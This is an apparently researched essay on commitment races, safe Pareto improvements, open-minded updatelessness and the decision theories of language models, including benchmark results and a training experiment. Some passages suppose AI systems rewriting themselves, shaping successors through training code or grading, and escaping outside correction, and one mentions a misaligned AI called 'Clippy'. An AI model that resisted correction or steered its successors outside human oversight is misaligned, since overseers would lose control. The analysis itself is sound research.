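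Suppose an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni argues that this reliably prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents do the same, or if the other side will choose the best response to the agent's policy. The second condition is doubtful because the agent itself refuses to choose its policy that way for fear of exploitation, and the other side may refuse for the same reason.

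The first condition requires more than a shared decision theory. Two agents might both accept UDT but model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have to bargain long before they are ideally rational. There is also no single best way to bargain that every agent would eventually learn, because what works depends on the other party. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will learn different habits from one that has mostly met fanatics.

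DiGiovanni also questions whether competition would favour LDT over CDT. A CDT agent can turn itself into Son-of-CDT, and it is not obvious that going further and becoming an LDT agent would bring it more resources.

Updatelessness helps with some careless commitments. An updateless agent might avoid a clash that would arise only because it had overlooked a compromise, particularly if it could revise its prior when it met a kind of opponent it had never imagined. But if two updateless agents each refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, they face the original game of Chicken again, with both choosing at the same time.

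### Delaying the moment when commitments bind

If haste causes the crash, a rule could make hasty commitments reversible. The **Boomerang protocol** is such a rule, named for a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it. Agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which records the time of each. A commitment binds only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it before then.

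Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen hers, does the same. In ordinary Chicken they would now crash. Under the protocol:

1. Both can see that the commitments clash and that Alice's came first.
2. Each sends the authority a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The seal stops them from starting a new race to announce their decisions.
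3. Only Bob, whose commitment binds later, may make his decision depend on hers. He writes that he will withdraw unless she does.
4. Alice decides to keep her commitment. When they open the decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

A further rule lets them improve on this result. Bob might propose that they both stop, that he publicly call Alice the braver driver, and that he pay her 1 unit. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 10. The rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that Bob's new promise becomes binding, even though that happens after her own deadline.

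Under the protocol, agents still race to register first, and Bob can still refuse to yield, either in the hope that Alice will back down or to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol's main weakness is that it works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere. An agent that can rewrite its own code can commit without the authority's permission. Alice might also announce her decision and pay a trusted third party to seal and submit it, which would make her commitment credible before the minute was up. The protocol also can't help agents that never communicate and only predict one another.

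### Making failed bargains less costly

A second remedy leaves the clashing demands in place but makes the clash less harmful. A **safe Pareto improvement** is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, and sometimes better off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For instance, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each having the same chance of winning the lottery as it would have had of winning the war.

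Another example is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose a criminal might threaten to burn down a house unless its owner's AI agent pays. The owner could build the agent to respond just as strongly to a threat to delete a worthless file. The criminal can then threaten the file and expect the same payment, but if the agent refuses, the owner loses only the file. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that this leaves the threatener no worse off, whereas a commitment to ignore all threats does not. But the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the file.

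In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would choose such an arrangement for themselves. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both owners get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

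The proposed solution is a *renegotiation program*, which can read the other side's program and works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the original strategy.

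Here both assistants could propose moving from a clash to slot 3, which gives each owner 1 instead of nothing. But they might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of results it would accept and adjust that set to the other program. They prove that, under certain conditions, agents always have a best strategy that guarantees them at least their lowest payoff among efficient outcomes, which are those that leave no room for a Pareto improvement. This payoff is 1 in the scheduling game and −10 in the Chicken table, where a crash gives −100.

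This guarantee is safe to offer because a rival gets no more from it than it would by giving in completely. The rival therefore has little reason to become more stubborn when the guarantee is available.

The proof assumes that the agents submit their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code exactly. When two programs look equally good to an agent, it must choose the one that accepts more ways of renegotiating. The agents must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallback to the results they accept.

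This last condition may not hold, because protection against the damage from conflict may encourage agents to take more risks. DiGiovanni's 2023 post describes a misaligned AI called Clippy that refuses to join a scheme for avoiding conflict because it fears that its opponent, Friendly, will demand more once both know that a conflict would do little damage. Friendly could promise to demand the same amount whether or not Clippy joins, but it would have to prove what it would have done if Clippy had stayed out.

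*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists simultaneous commitment, the beliefs about punishment, and the ability to verify what others would have done as the assumptions that most need study. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without simultaneous commitment. The agenda also acknowledges that the 2024 algorithm needs repair, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

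Other papers have tried to relax the need to read code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that an observer can check from the game's outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) has players settle a version of Chicken through a substitute game with the same structure but better payoffs. Moves in the substitute game have no effect until the players commit to act on its result.

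None of this stops agents from racing to commit first. The agenda gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands conflict, but a rival that knew about the promise would exploit it. A safe Pareto improvement would leave both demands at 60% and reduce the damage when they conflict.

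A hasty commitment can also rule out the remedy. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions initial tests of whether current models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni leads this research at the Center, which says a staff shortage is holding it back.

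But waiting can also be risky. Agents may have less reason to accept a safe Pareto improvement once one of them has moved, so an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to use one. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If it sets its demands first, knowing that threats will later target a surrogate goal instead of what it values, it risks little by demanding too much, and others may then refuse to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore warns that efforts to prevent rash commitments could delay useful ones for too long.

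## Can an updateless agent revise its prior without losing its commitments?

An agent that could commit early and later correct the beliefs behind its commitment would not have to choose between committing too early and committing too late. But it must correct only some of those beliefs, because an agent that reconsidered its policy whenever it learned anything would just be updating, and its rivals would have no reason to take its commitments seriously. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes to an agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

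Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a way for an updateless agent to revise its prior without losing its commitments in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They fear that commitment races could push early AI systems into adopting a policy before the systems have thought of some of the possibilities that matter. For example, a system might commit to a bargaining position without having thought of the other side's idea of fairness.

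### Possibilities the agent never thought of

Being unsure whether something is true differs from never having thought of it. A board game player may be unsure what the opponent will do, or may not know that one of the rules exists. **Awareness growth** means coming to think of a possibility that was missing from one's prior, as when the player discovers the rule.

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, shows why the usual method of updating doesn't cover gaining a new concept. Suppose you classify people as liberal, centrist or conservative, and assign your friend Jan probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 respectively. If you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, you rescale the other two probabilities to 3/5 and 2/5. But suppose you instead acquire the concept of a leftist, without learning anything new about Jan. You never assigned a probability to Jan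 being a leftist, so you have nothing to rescale.

An updateless agent's policy has a similar gap, because it covers only the possibilities the agent could think of when it chose the policy. The agent can't plan ahead for the others because, as Pettigrew points out, you can't ask yourself how you would respond to a particular new idea without already having the idea. But you can be disposed to respond to something in a certain way without ever having imagined it. A designer could therefore give an agent a general procedure for handling new possibilities, even if neither of them can list those possibilities.

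The simplest procedure is for the agent to ignore any new possibilities it becomes aware of. Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-mindedly updateless* if it keeps to its current plan however its awareness grows. Such an agent keeps its commitments, but it does badly if its prior left out something important. Its plan may also become impossible to follow, for instance if it discovers a rule that forbids the move it was going to make. It would then need another way to choose, such as following the nearest plan that is still possible.

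An *open-mindedly updateless* agent does the following whenever its awareness grows:

1. It works out the prior it should have had at "time 0", the point at which it became updateless, if it had been aware then of everything it is aware of now.
2. It looks for the policy that is best by this revised prior, considering only policies that match what it has already done.
3. It follows that policy until its awareness grows again.

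The agent adds the new possibility to its prior but does not update on its observations. It chooses the strategy it would have committed to at the start if it had considered that possibility, rather than the one it would commit to now. The method resembles Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which also judges strategies by the agent's initial probabilities, except that here those probabilities can change.

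### Chicken with an unforeseen opponent

The main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. Each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). The predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

At first, Alice conceives only of a "normal" predictor, who makes the best reply to her policy. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1. So she commits to daring whatever happens.

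Then she sees the predictor dare, which her prior gave zero probability. This makes her think of another type of predictor, one that dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", though it needn't be irrational. It could have an unusual preference for crashing, or it could have dared because it wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve.

An open-minded Alice now asks what probability *p* she should have given the crazy type at the start. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she swerves in response to a dare, both types will dare and she gets −1. So swerving is better if *p* is above 1/10.

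The next table compares three versions of Alice after she has seen the predictor dare and thought of the crazy type. The expected values use the revised prior.

| How Alice chooses | Act if *p* is 5% | Value of that policy | Act if *p* is 50% | Value of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the dare | Swerves | −1 | Swerves | −1 |
| Closed-minded | Dares | −0.5 | Dares | −5 |
| Open-minded | Dares | −0.5 | Swerves | −1 |

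If Alice updates, she takes the dare as already made, so she compares −1 with −10 and always swerves. This is why normal predictors can bully her. The open-minded Alice compares whole policies, so at 5% she dares even though she can see a crash coming. She keeps her commitment if it was a good one by the revised prior and drops it otherwise.

One reader objected that Alice doesn't need a new procedure for this, because she could give some probability at the start to "something I haven't thought of" and commit less firmly. Macé and colleagues agree that such a catch-all could prevent some rash commitments. But it doesn't settle whether Alice should judge her commitment by her old prior or a revised one once she has thought of the crazy type in particular.

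### How a rival can exploit an open mind

Suppose the revised *p* would be 50% and the predictor is actually normal. The predictor knows that a dare will make Alice think of the crazy type, revise her prior and swerve. So it dares, and Alice gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if a rival could find it best to make the agent aware of something, and the policies that then look best to the agent do worse against that rival than its old policies would have. Both comparisons use the agent's new beliefs.

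The example shows that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior. When *p* is above 1/10, the only optimal policy is to swerve after a dare, but the only unexploitable one is to dare regardless. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can change an agent's mind by making it aware of a fact, and changing its mind is worse in the worlds where the adversary does this but better on average across all worlds.

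There are therefore two versions of open-minded updatelessness:

- ***Ex ante* optimal:** the agent always adopts the policy that is best by its revised prior, even if a rival can exploit this.
- **Unexploitable:** the agent does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

Macé and colleagues prefer the *ex ante* optimal version because they think the other version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In Chicken, daring regardless gets Alice a payoff 1 higher against a normal predictor but 9 lower against a crazy one. At even odds, refusing to be exploited lowers her average payoff by 4. An agent that endorses its revised prior has no reason to accept that loss.

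A critic replied that this does nothing to ease the commitment race, because rivals could compete to surprise an open-minded agent with threats it had never imagined and rely on it to revise its prior and give in. The defence is that Alice would have chosen to swerve at 50% even if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, and normal predictors would have exploited her then too. Being open-minded therefore leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have, and it gives rivals a reason to tell her only about possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway.

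This defence is convincing if Alice ends up with the right value of *p*, but a rival may be able to influence *p* by choosing what she becomes aware of. Suppose she divides her probability equally among the types of predictor she can think of. If she knows of one normal type and one crazy type, *p* is 1/2 and she swerves. If she also thought of nine more types that make the best reply to her policy, *p* would be 1/11 and she would dare. A rival would gain by telling her about the crazy type and keeping quiet about the others.

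### Letting old observations count

Awareness growth doesn't help an agent that conceived of every possibility from the start. In the weekly mugging, the agent always knew that the coin could land either way, so it keeps paying Omega. An open-minded agent can stop if it concludes on reflection that its chance of winning should have been 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2, but if the coin was fair, it has nothing to revise and keeps paying.

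Demski's Eventual Learning would make the agent stop in that case too. Let *P*ₙ be the probabilities the agent would have if it had updated on everything it observed up to time *n*. At time *t*, *in defense of open minded udt* has the agent follow UDT using

*P*₍f(t)₎

as its prior, where f(*t*) is a number that keeps growing without limit. The agent can lag far behind its observations, but it eventually uses each of them.

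For example, suppose the lag is ten weeks and the agent sees in week 1 that it has lost the toss. It pays for ten weeks and then stops, because from week 11 its prior includes the result. If Omega used a fresh coin each week, the agent would keep paying, since its prior would never include the latest toss. This is why Demski wants the agent to learn slowly. The definition doesn't require any lag, so an agent that updates at once also satisfies it.

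The drawback is that the agent would want to rewrite itself. Before the toss, ten weeks of paying have an expected value of 10 × $4,950 = $49,500, and the agent gives up another $4,950 for every later week it refuses to pay. It would therefore gain by binding itself to keep paying, and it would still want to do so in week 5, when it is acting on a prior that leaves out the toss. Demski presents Eventual Learning mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that every rational agent must satisfy it.

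Learning-UDT requires that, for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by *P*ₙ. This includes *P*₀, the original prior, so the agent's later decisions must be best by both that prior and the probabilities it would have after updating. No agent can meet this condition in the weekly mugging, where the original prior favours paying forever and every later set of probabilities favours refusing.

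An agent could meet the condition by following ordinary UDT with a prior that limits how long one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. It would then have no more reason to rewrite itself than any other UDT agent. But it could not take endless muggings and Lizard World seriously. The imaginary critic in *in defense of open minded udt* objects that this makes the agent "delusional" unless reality has the same limits, and Demski concedes for the sake of argument that such cases are possible.

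Demski offers two partial defences of limiting the dependencies between worlds. First, theories of learning often assume a world without deadly traps, and this limit could play the same role. Second, an agent with limited computing power can believe in only so many specific dependencies at a time, so some limit may hold without being assumed. It is an open question whether a prior can be broad enough for an agent to learn what problem it faces, yet narrow enough for ordinary UDT to satisfy the condition.

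### Bargaining among hypotheses

Another approach treats the hypotheses in the agent's prior like parties to a negotiation. Scott Garrabrant and a LessWrong author called Diffractor both suggested it to Demski. Ordinary UDT can sacrifice one hypothesis completely if another gains enough. A bargaining rule such as the Nash solution multiplies the hypotheses' gains, so an outcome that leaves any hypothesis with no gain scores zero.

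*in defense of open minded udt* illustrates this with a version of the weekly mugging in which the agent starts with $500 and Omega comes only five times. If the agent lost the toss, it loses $100 each time it pays, and if it won, it gains $10,000 for each payment it would have made had it lost. Demski assumes that both branches would have $0 if they failed to agree, so the rule maximises the product of their final wealth.

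| Payments | Wealth if it won | Wealth if it lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The bargaining agent pays twice and then refuses. A UDT agent pays all five times, because this averages $25,250 across the two branches, compared with $10,400 for paying twice. The bargaining agent in effect stops treating the coin as fair. If money matters equally at every level of wealth, paying exactly twice is a best policy only for an agent that puts its chance of winning at 1 in 101, which gives each payment an expected value of zero.

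The fallback of $0 is important here. If the branches instead kept their $500 when they failed to agree, there would be no deal to make, because the losing branch could only lose by paying and the winning branch would have nothing to offer it in return.

*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule with a different fallback, which is whatever each hypothesis would get from an agent that simply updates. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, and chooses the policy π that maximises the product over all *i* of

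E[ U | π, *H*ᵢ ] − E[ U | updating, *H*ᵢ ].

The agent must consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, because two large losses would otherwise multiply into a large positive number.

Demski applies the rule to the AI that doesn't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows. In this version of the example, humans also care what the AI does in the world where their values are different.

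| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected utility by the 50–50 prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Ordinary UDT makes rainbows in both worlds. Geometric UDT can't, because humans who value puppies would get 0, whereas an updating AI would have given them 90. In this example, no policy can improve the outcome under one hypothesis without worsening it under the other, so Geometric UDT can't do better than making whatever humans turn out to value.

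The rule does use updatelessness when both sides can gain. Suppose each world were much better suited to making what the other world's humans value, so that a universe full of puppies in the rainbow world, or of rainbows in the puppy world, was worth 300. An updating AI would still make what its own world's humans value, which would be worth only 100 or 90. Geometric UDT, like ordinary UDT, would have each world make what the other's humans value, and each set of values would get 300.

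Demski distinguishes the agent's *honest prior*, which describes what it believes, from its *fair prior*, under which its chosen policy would look best. A fair prior provably exists for a policy if no other policy would make everyone better off. The agent is still a UDT agent under its fair prior, even though it gives up 5 units of expected utility under its honest prior in the table above.

Whether the agent would want to rewrite itself depends on which standard it uses to judge the rewrite. If it uses its honest prior, it would give up as much as 5 units to become an ordinary UDT agent that always makes rainbows. If it also uses the bargaining rule for this decision, it will refuse, because the rewrite would leave the puppy hypothesis with less than the fallback. It seems that the agent would keep the rule as long as the rule governs every decision, including decisions about the rule, but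 Demski doesn't prove this.

Demski argues that Geometric UDT is better for humans' true values, whatever they are. This is right compared with an AI that updates, but not always compared with ordinary UDT. Humans who value rainbows would get 200 from ordinary UDT and only 100 from Geometric UDT, so Geometric UDT works like insurance for the hypothesis that would otherwise lose everything.

A more serious problem is that one pair of opposed hypotheses can disable the rule. Suppose the prior also includes a hypothesis that humans want as many paperclips as possible and another that they want as few as possible. Any policy that does better under one does worse under the other, so every permitted policy has a gain of zero under both. This makes the whole product zero, and the rule no longer ranks the policy worth 300 above the fallback. A broad prior will contain many such pairs. Demski suggests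 that the agent might bargain only on behalf of a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes humans' actual values, but someone would have to choose the coalition.

In Demski's *coherent care* (2026), how an agent divides its prior into hypotheses determines how updateless it is. Geometric UDT is the same as ordinary UDT if the agent puts everything into a single hypothesis, but the agent behaves like one that updates if it makes each possible world a separate hypothesis. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that treats the two outcomes of the coin toss as separate hypotheses refuses to pay Omega, because under the hypothesis that it lost the toss, it would give up money and get nothing back. Demski interprets the division as the agent's uncertainty about what it ought to care about, so an agent that cares only about the real world would be entitled to refuse. Demski says this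 picture is not completely worked out.

### What stays fixed in an open-minded agent?

Each of these proposals lets the agent escape its first prior by relying on something else it doesn't revise. Eventual Learning relies on a schedule for when observations start to count, and Geometric UDT relies on a division into hypotheses and a fallback. The open-minded agent of Macé and colleagues relies on its principles for setting priors. It also keeps judging its policies from time 0, much as Son-of-CDT keeps using the counterfactuals from seven o'clock.

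The principles matter because nothing else settles how likely a new possibility should have been. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, is that awareness growth should not change the relative probabilities of possibilities the agent already knew about. This rule doesn't determine the new possibility's probability, so Alice can't use it to decide whether *p* is 5% or 50%.

Even the part of the rule that keeps old ratios fixed seems to be wrong. Pettigrew retells a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. While staying with your friend Bob, you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord, so you give "it is Bob" and "it is a tenant" a probability of one half each. Then it occurs to you that Bob may have a flatmate who is also a tenant. If the old ratios stay fixed, "it is Bob" must remain as likely as "it is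 a tenant", which leaves no probability for the flatmate.

Pettigrew adds an example in which someone first assigns a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learns that liberals divide into two quite different groups. This person might reasonably assign one quarter to each of the four positions, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal to one half. Pettigrew imagines them explaining that they would have set these probabilities from the outset if they had known about all four positions. An open-minded agent reasons in the same way.

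Pettigrew also takes six standard arguments for the usual way of updating on evidence and applies them to awareness growth. The arguments all support the same rule for evidence, but they reach different conclusions about awareness growth. Some allow any response, some require the agent to keep all its old probabilities, and others require only that its old probabilities be an average of the ones it might end up with. An agent can meet this last requirement even if it responds strangely to one new idea, as long as it would respond to some other new idea with an equally strange change in the opposite direction. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to new ideas much less than responses to new evidence.

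This conclusion doesn't follow if the evidence always determines a single correct set of probabilities, because an agent could then work them out afresh whenever it became aware of a new possibility. If the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, two agents that become aware of the same possibility may both reason well and still reach different values of *p*. In Chicken, one may swerve and the other crash because they started with different principles.

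Macé and colleagues treat these principles as an input to their model. Alice might use the principle of indifference, which would give each of the two types of predictor a probability of one half, or she might favour simpler hypotheses. More realistically, she might consider what kinds of evolution could have shaped the predictor and how often they would produce one that always dares. Macé and colleagues also think an agent should be able to revisit its commitments if it discovers better principles. But the agent can recognise a principle as better only by a standard it already has.

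The authors are not sure that any reasonable principles exist for setting priors over mathematics. Suppose an agent first thinks of a theorem at the same moment as it finds a proof. Open-minded updatelessness requires the agent to work out how likely it should have considered the theorem before it had the proof, and nobody knows how to set such probabilities well. This problem affects every theory that uses priors over mathematics, as the authors say, but it means open-mindedness doesn't correct an updateless agent's early mathematical guesses.

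The agent must also separate new ideas from new evidence, which can arrive together. Alice thinks of the crazy type only because she sees the predictor dare. She is supposed to add that type to her prior without treating the dare as evidence for it. Otherwise, she will set *p* too high and swerve more often than she should.

*Coherent Care* suggests a way for an agent to keep track of the difference. An ordinary UDT agent needs its designer to supply a prior. Demski considers this a real disadvantage compared with CDT and EDT, which can use the agent's current beliefs. He proposes that the agent carry two sets of probabilities, one for what it now believes and one for the prior by which it judges its policies. As the agent's concepts change, it could revise the prior along with its current beliefs. The proposal lets the agent represent a revised prior but doesn't specify how the agent should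 revise it.

### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

An open-minded agent may still decide to give up its openness and commit to a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues think that it would want to do this only if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Staying open-minded takes more computation than following a fixed policy.
2. The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
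3. Others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, even when everything else about them is the same.

The first condition will often hold to some extent, since an open-minded agent may have to compare all its policies again whenever it has a new idea. The second could hold for an agent that expects others to try to talk it into a different prior. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its prior. If it is, future changes of mind could do it more harm, so it has more reason to prevent them.

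The third condition is the hardest to avoid in a commitment race. A rival may find a fixed policy easier to simulate than one that depends on ideas the agent hasn't had yet, so a closed-minded agent can make more effective commitments.

The existing model doesn't yet cover this choice, because it requires an agent to have beliefs about what it will believe after its awareness grows. But Chicken suggests how the choice could go wrong. Suppose Alice, who still thinks all predictors are normal, hears that predictors often surprise open-minded drivers into swerving. She expects to get −1 if she keeps an open mind and 0 if she visibly closes it, so she closes it. If the prior she should have had gives crazy predictors a probability of 50%, her new policy has an expected payoff of −5. When a crazy predictor dares and she first thinks of that type, she can't correct the policy because she has already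 committed to ignoring the idea.

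## Are early design choices about decision theory permanent in AI systems?

An agent that has closed its mind may never reopen it, but someone else might do that for it. People retrain, replace and switch off AI systems, whereas the results about Son-of-CDT and updateless agents describe agents that nobody interferes with. In a real system, an early choice of decision theory is permanent only if four things are true:

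1. The system has a definite decision theory.
2. It can alter itself or shape its successors.
3. It judges such changes by the theory it already has.
4. Nobody outside the system will correct it.

Together these produce **lock-in**, a state in which an early choice persists because nothing inside or outside the system will change it. The theoretical results mostly support the third premise, assume the first two, and have no bearing on the fourth.

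### Does a language model have a decision theory?

The most widely used AI systems are language models, which developers train to predict text and then adjust with feedback and rewards. Nobody writes an expected-utility formula into them, so researchers have to test them to find out how they make decisions.

The main test is DTBench, which began as a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether a model can work out what CDT recommends in a given case. The capability questions have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 cover attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no agreed answers.

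Current models answer almost all of the capability questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). But a model can know exactly what CDT recommends without following it.

On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to prefer EDT to CDT. Anthropic found this pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, as cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). The correlation between capability and preference for EDT is about 0.8 across all companies' models and 0.97 among Anthropic's alone, and nobody has established why.

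The label "EDT" is a little misleading, because few of the questions separate EDT from LDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 of 100 trials. So the trend is better described as a move away from CDT.

The attitude scores also need careful reading. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Cooper set aside 16 that mixed in other issues, and EDT and LDT give the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17. One of the questions set aside asks whether an assistant must warn Alice after noticing that her program will train an AI agent to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The benchmark scores this as a CDT answer, but a model could say no because it thinks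 Alice has no need to know.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal check in which all the major models took one box. In another test, however, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording and one box when prompted to ignore what philosophers think. Models may also give the answer the user seems likely to want, and a user who brings up functional decision theory probably favors it.

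Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices instead of their opinions. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to itself, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and then had it play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected ten answers at each similarity level.

| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, and always cooperates from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
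| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but falls to zero above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The six models in the first row seem to follow EDT, treating their own choice as evidence about the other player's. In their written reasoning, they mostly aim to maximise their own payoff and rarely mention the good of both players. GPT 5.4 mini tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it can't influence, which is the CDT argument for defecting.

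But even the six don't follow one definite rule. Suppose the payoffs are those of the copied agent, with 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the score *m* is the probability that the other player makes the same move. If a player who doesn't match defects, cooperating is worth 2*m* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when *m* is above 50%. If a player who doesn't match makes the opposite move, defecting is worth *m* + 3(1 − *m*), and cooperation is better only when *m* is above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found models making each assumption, though the first was more common. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise.

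### Can training change a model's decision theory?

An experiment with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 shows how easily developers could shift a model's views without meaning to. Researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat high-scoring answers, as it played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

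For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by how well it did against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If the model cooperates 90% of the time, a cooperating answer earns about 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, while a defecting answer earns about 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training therefore favours defection, even though a model that always defects against its copies earns nothing. Like CDT, this scoring method compares the alternatives while holding the other copies' moves fixed.

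After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers switched from EDT to CDT and two switched the other way. None of the training prompts mentioned decision theory, though Kimi usually recognised the dilemma.

Training shifted Kimi's answers inconsistently. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether the LessWrong forum recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, it answered no every time, before and after training. LessWrong usually advises cooperating, so the trained model gave incompatible answers to nearly the same question.

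The experiment used an unusually direct method, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be in commercial training. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one of DTBench's developers took the opposite trend among released models as a sign that companies aren't yet doing much training of this kind.

For now, the first premise is mostly false. Language models have leanings that vary with the wording and the situation, and nobody has shown that any of them follows one theory throughout. That could change. Kundu and colleagues built a simple formula in which an agent treats its similarity to the other player as the chance that the other player will copy a change in its strategy. Models that spent more effort on reasoning matched the formula more closely. A system trained to pursue goals consistently over long periods might come much closer to having a definite theory.

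### Who writes the successor?

The theorems about self-modification concern agents that choose their own successors. A language model's developers choose its training data and scoring rule, and training then produces the model's opinions. Kimi, for example, did not choose its new opinions. One model's decision theory therefore need not carry over to the next.

A decision theory could still be hard to escape if the usual training methods tend to produce it. James Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a common class of reinforcement learning agents can settle only on CDT-like behaviour in certain settings where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. Newcomb's problem is such a setting, because the predictor responds to how likely the agent is to take one box. If developers keep using these methods, each new model might lean towards CDT without inheriting it from an earlier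 one.

However, developers can change the scoring rule. If they reward the pair's total score in Kimi's game, two cooperators get 2, a mixed pair gets 1 and two defectors get 0, so training favours cooperation. Companies probably already use shared rewards when they train teams of agents.

The second premise becomes more plausible as AI systems take over parts of this work. A system can influence its successors without editing its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It could write the training code, as Alice's assistant might, or grade the next model's answers. Suppose the grader scores a model by how well it expects that model to do. It will expect a model that takes one box to find the million, so it will reward one-boxing. The new model will then learn to choose as EDT would, and the grader's way of forming expectations would matter more than the new model's own views.

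### Would a system judge changes by its current theory?

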